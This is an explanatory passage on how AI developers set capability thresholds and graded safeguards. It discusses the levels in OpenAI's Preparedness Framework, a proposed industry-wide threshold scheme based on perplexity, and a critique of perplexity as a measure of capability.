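Another possibility is to have more levels, with stricter safeguards at each. OpenAI's first framework had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, but the second kept only the top two. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that the lower levels had little practical effect, but argues that they helped people think about how dangerous a model was on a continuous scale. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it made the change because each of the two remaining levels leads to specific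 commitments.

With more levels, more models fall near a line between two of them, but each mistake matters less because the wrong verdict puts a model only one step too high or too low. OpenAI already combines a fixed line with graded safeguards. The Critical rating triggered a fixed set of duties, but the company gives vetted security researchers more access to Astra's hacking abilities than it gives ordinary users, and makes the model refuse more requests from accounts that look risky.

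In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a series of fixed capability thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The main measure would be perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

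Perplexity avoids much of the randomness in other tests because testers read the probabilities directly from the model, without random draws or a grader. With a large enough body of text, the result would be very precise. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity covers only pretraining and that scores vary with the tokenizer and data, which makes it hard to compare models from different companies. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together, although almost three years of progress in post-training and reasoning separate them. A threshold based on perplexity alone could have put both models on the same side.
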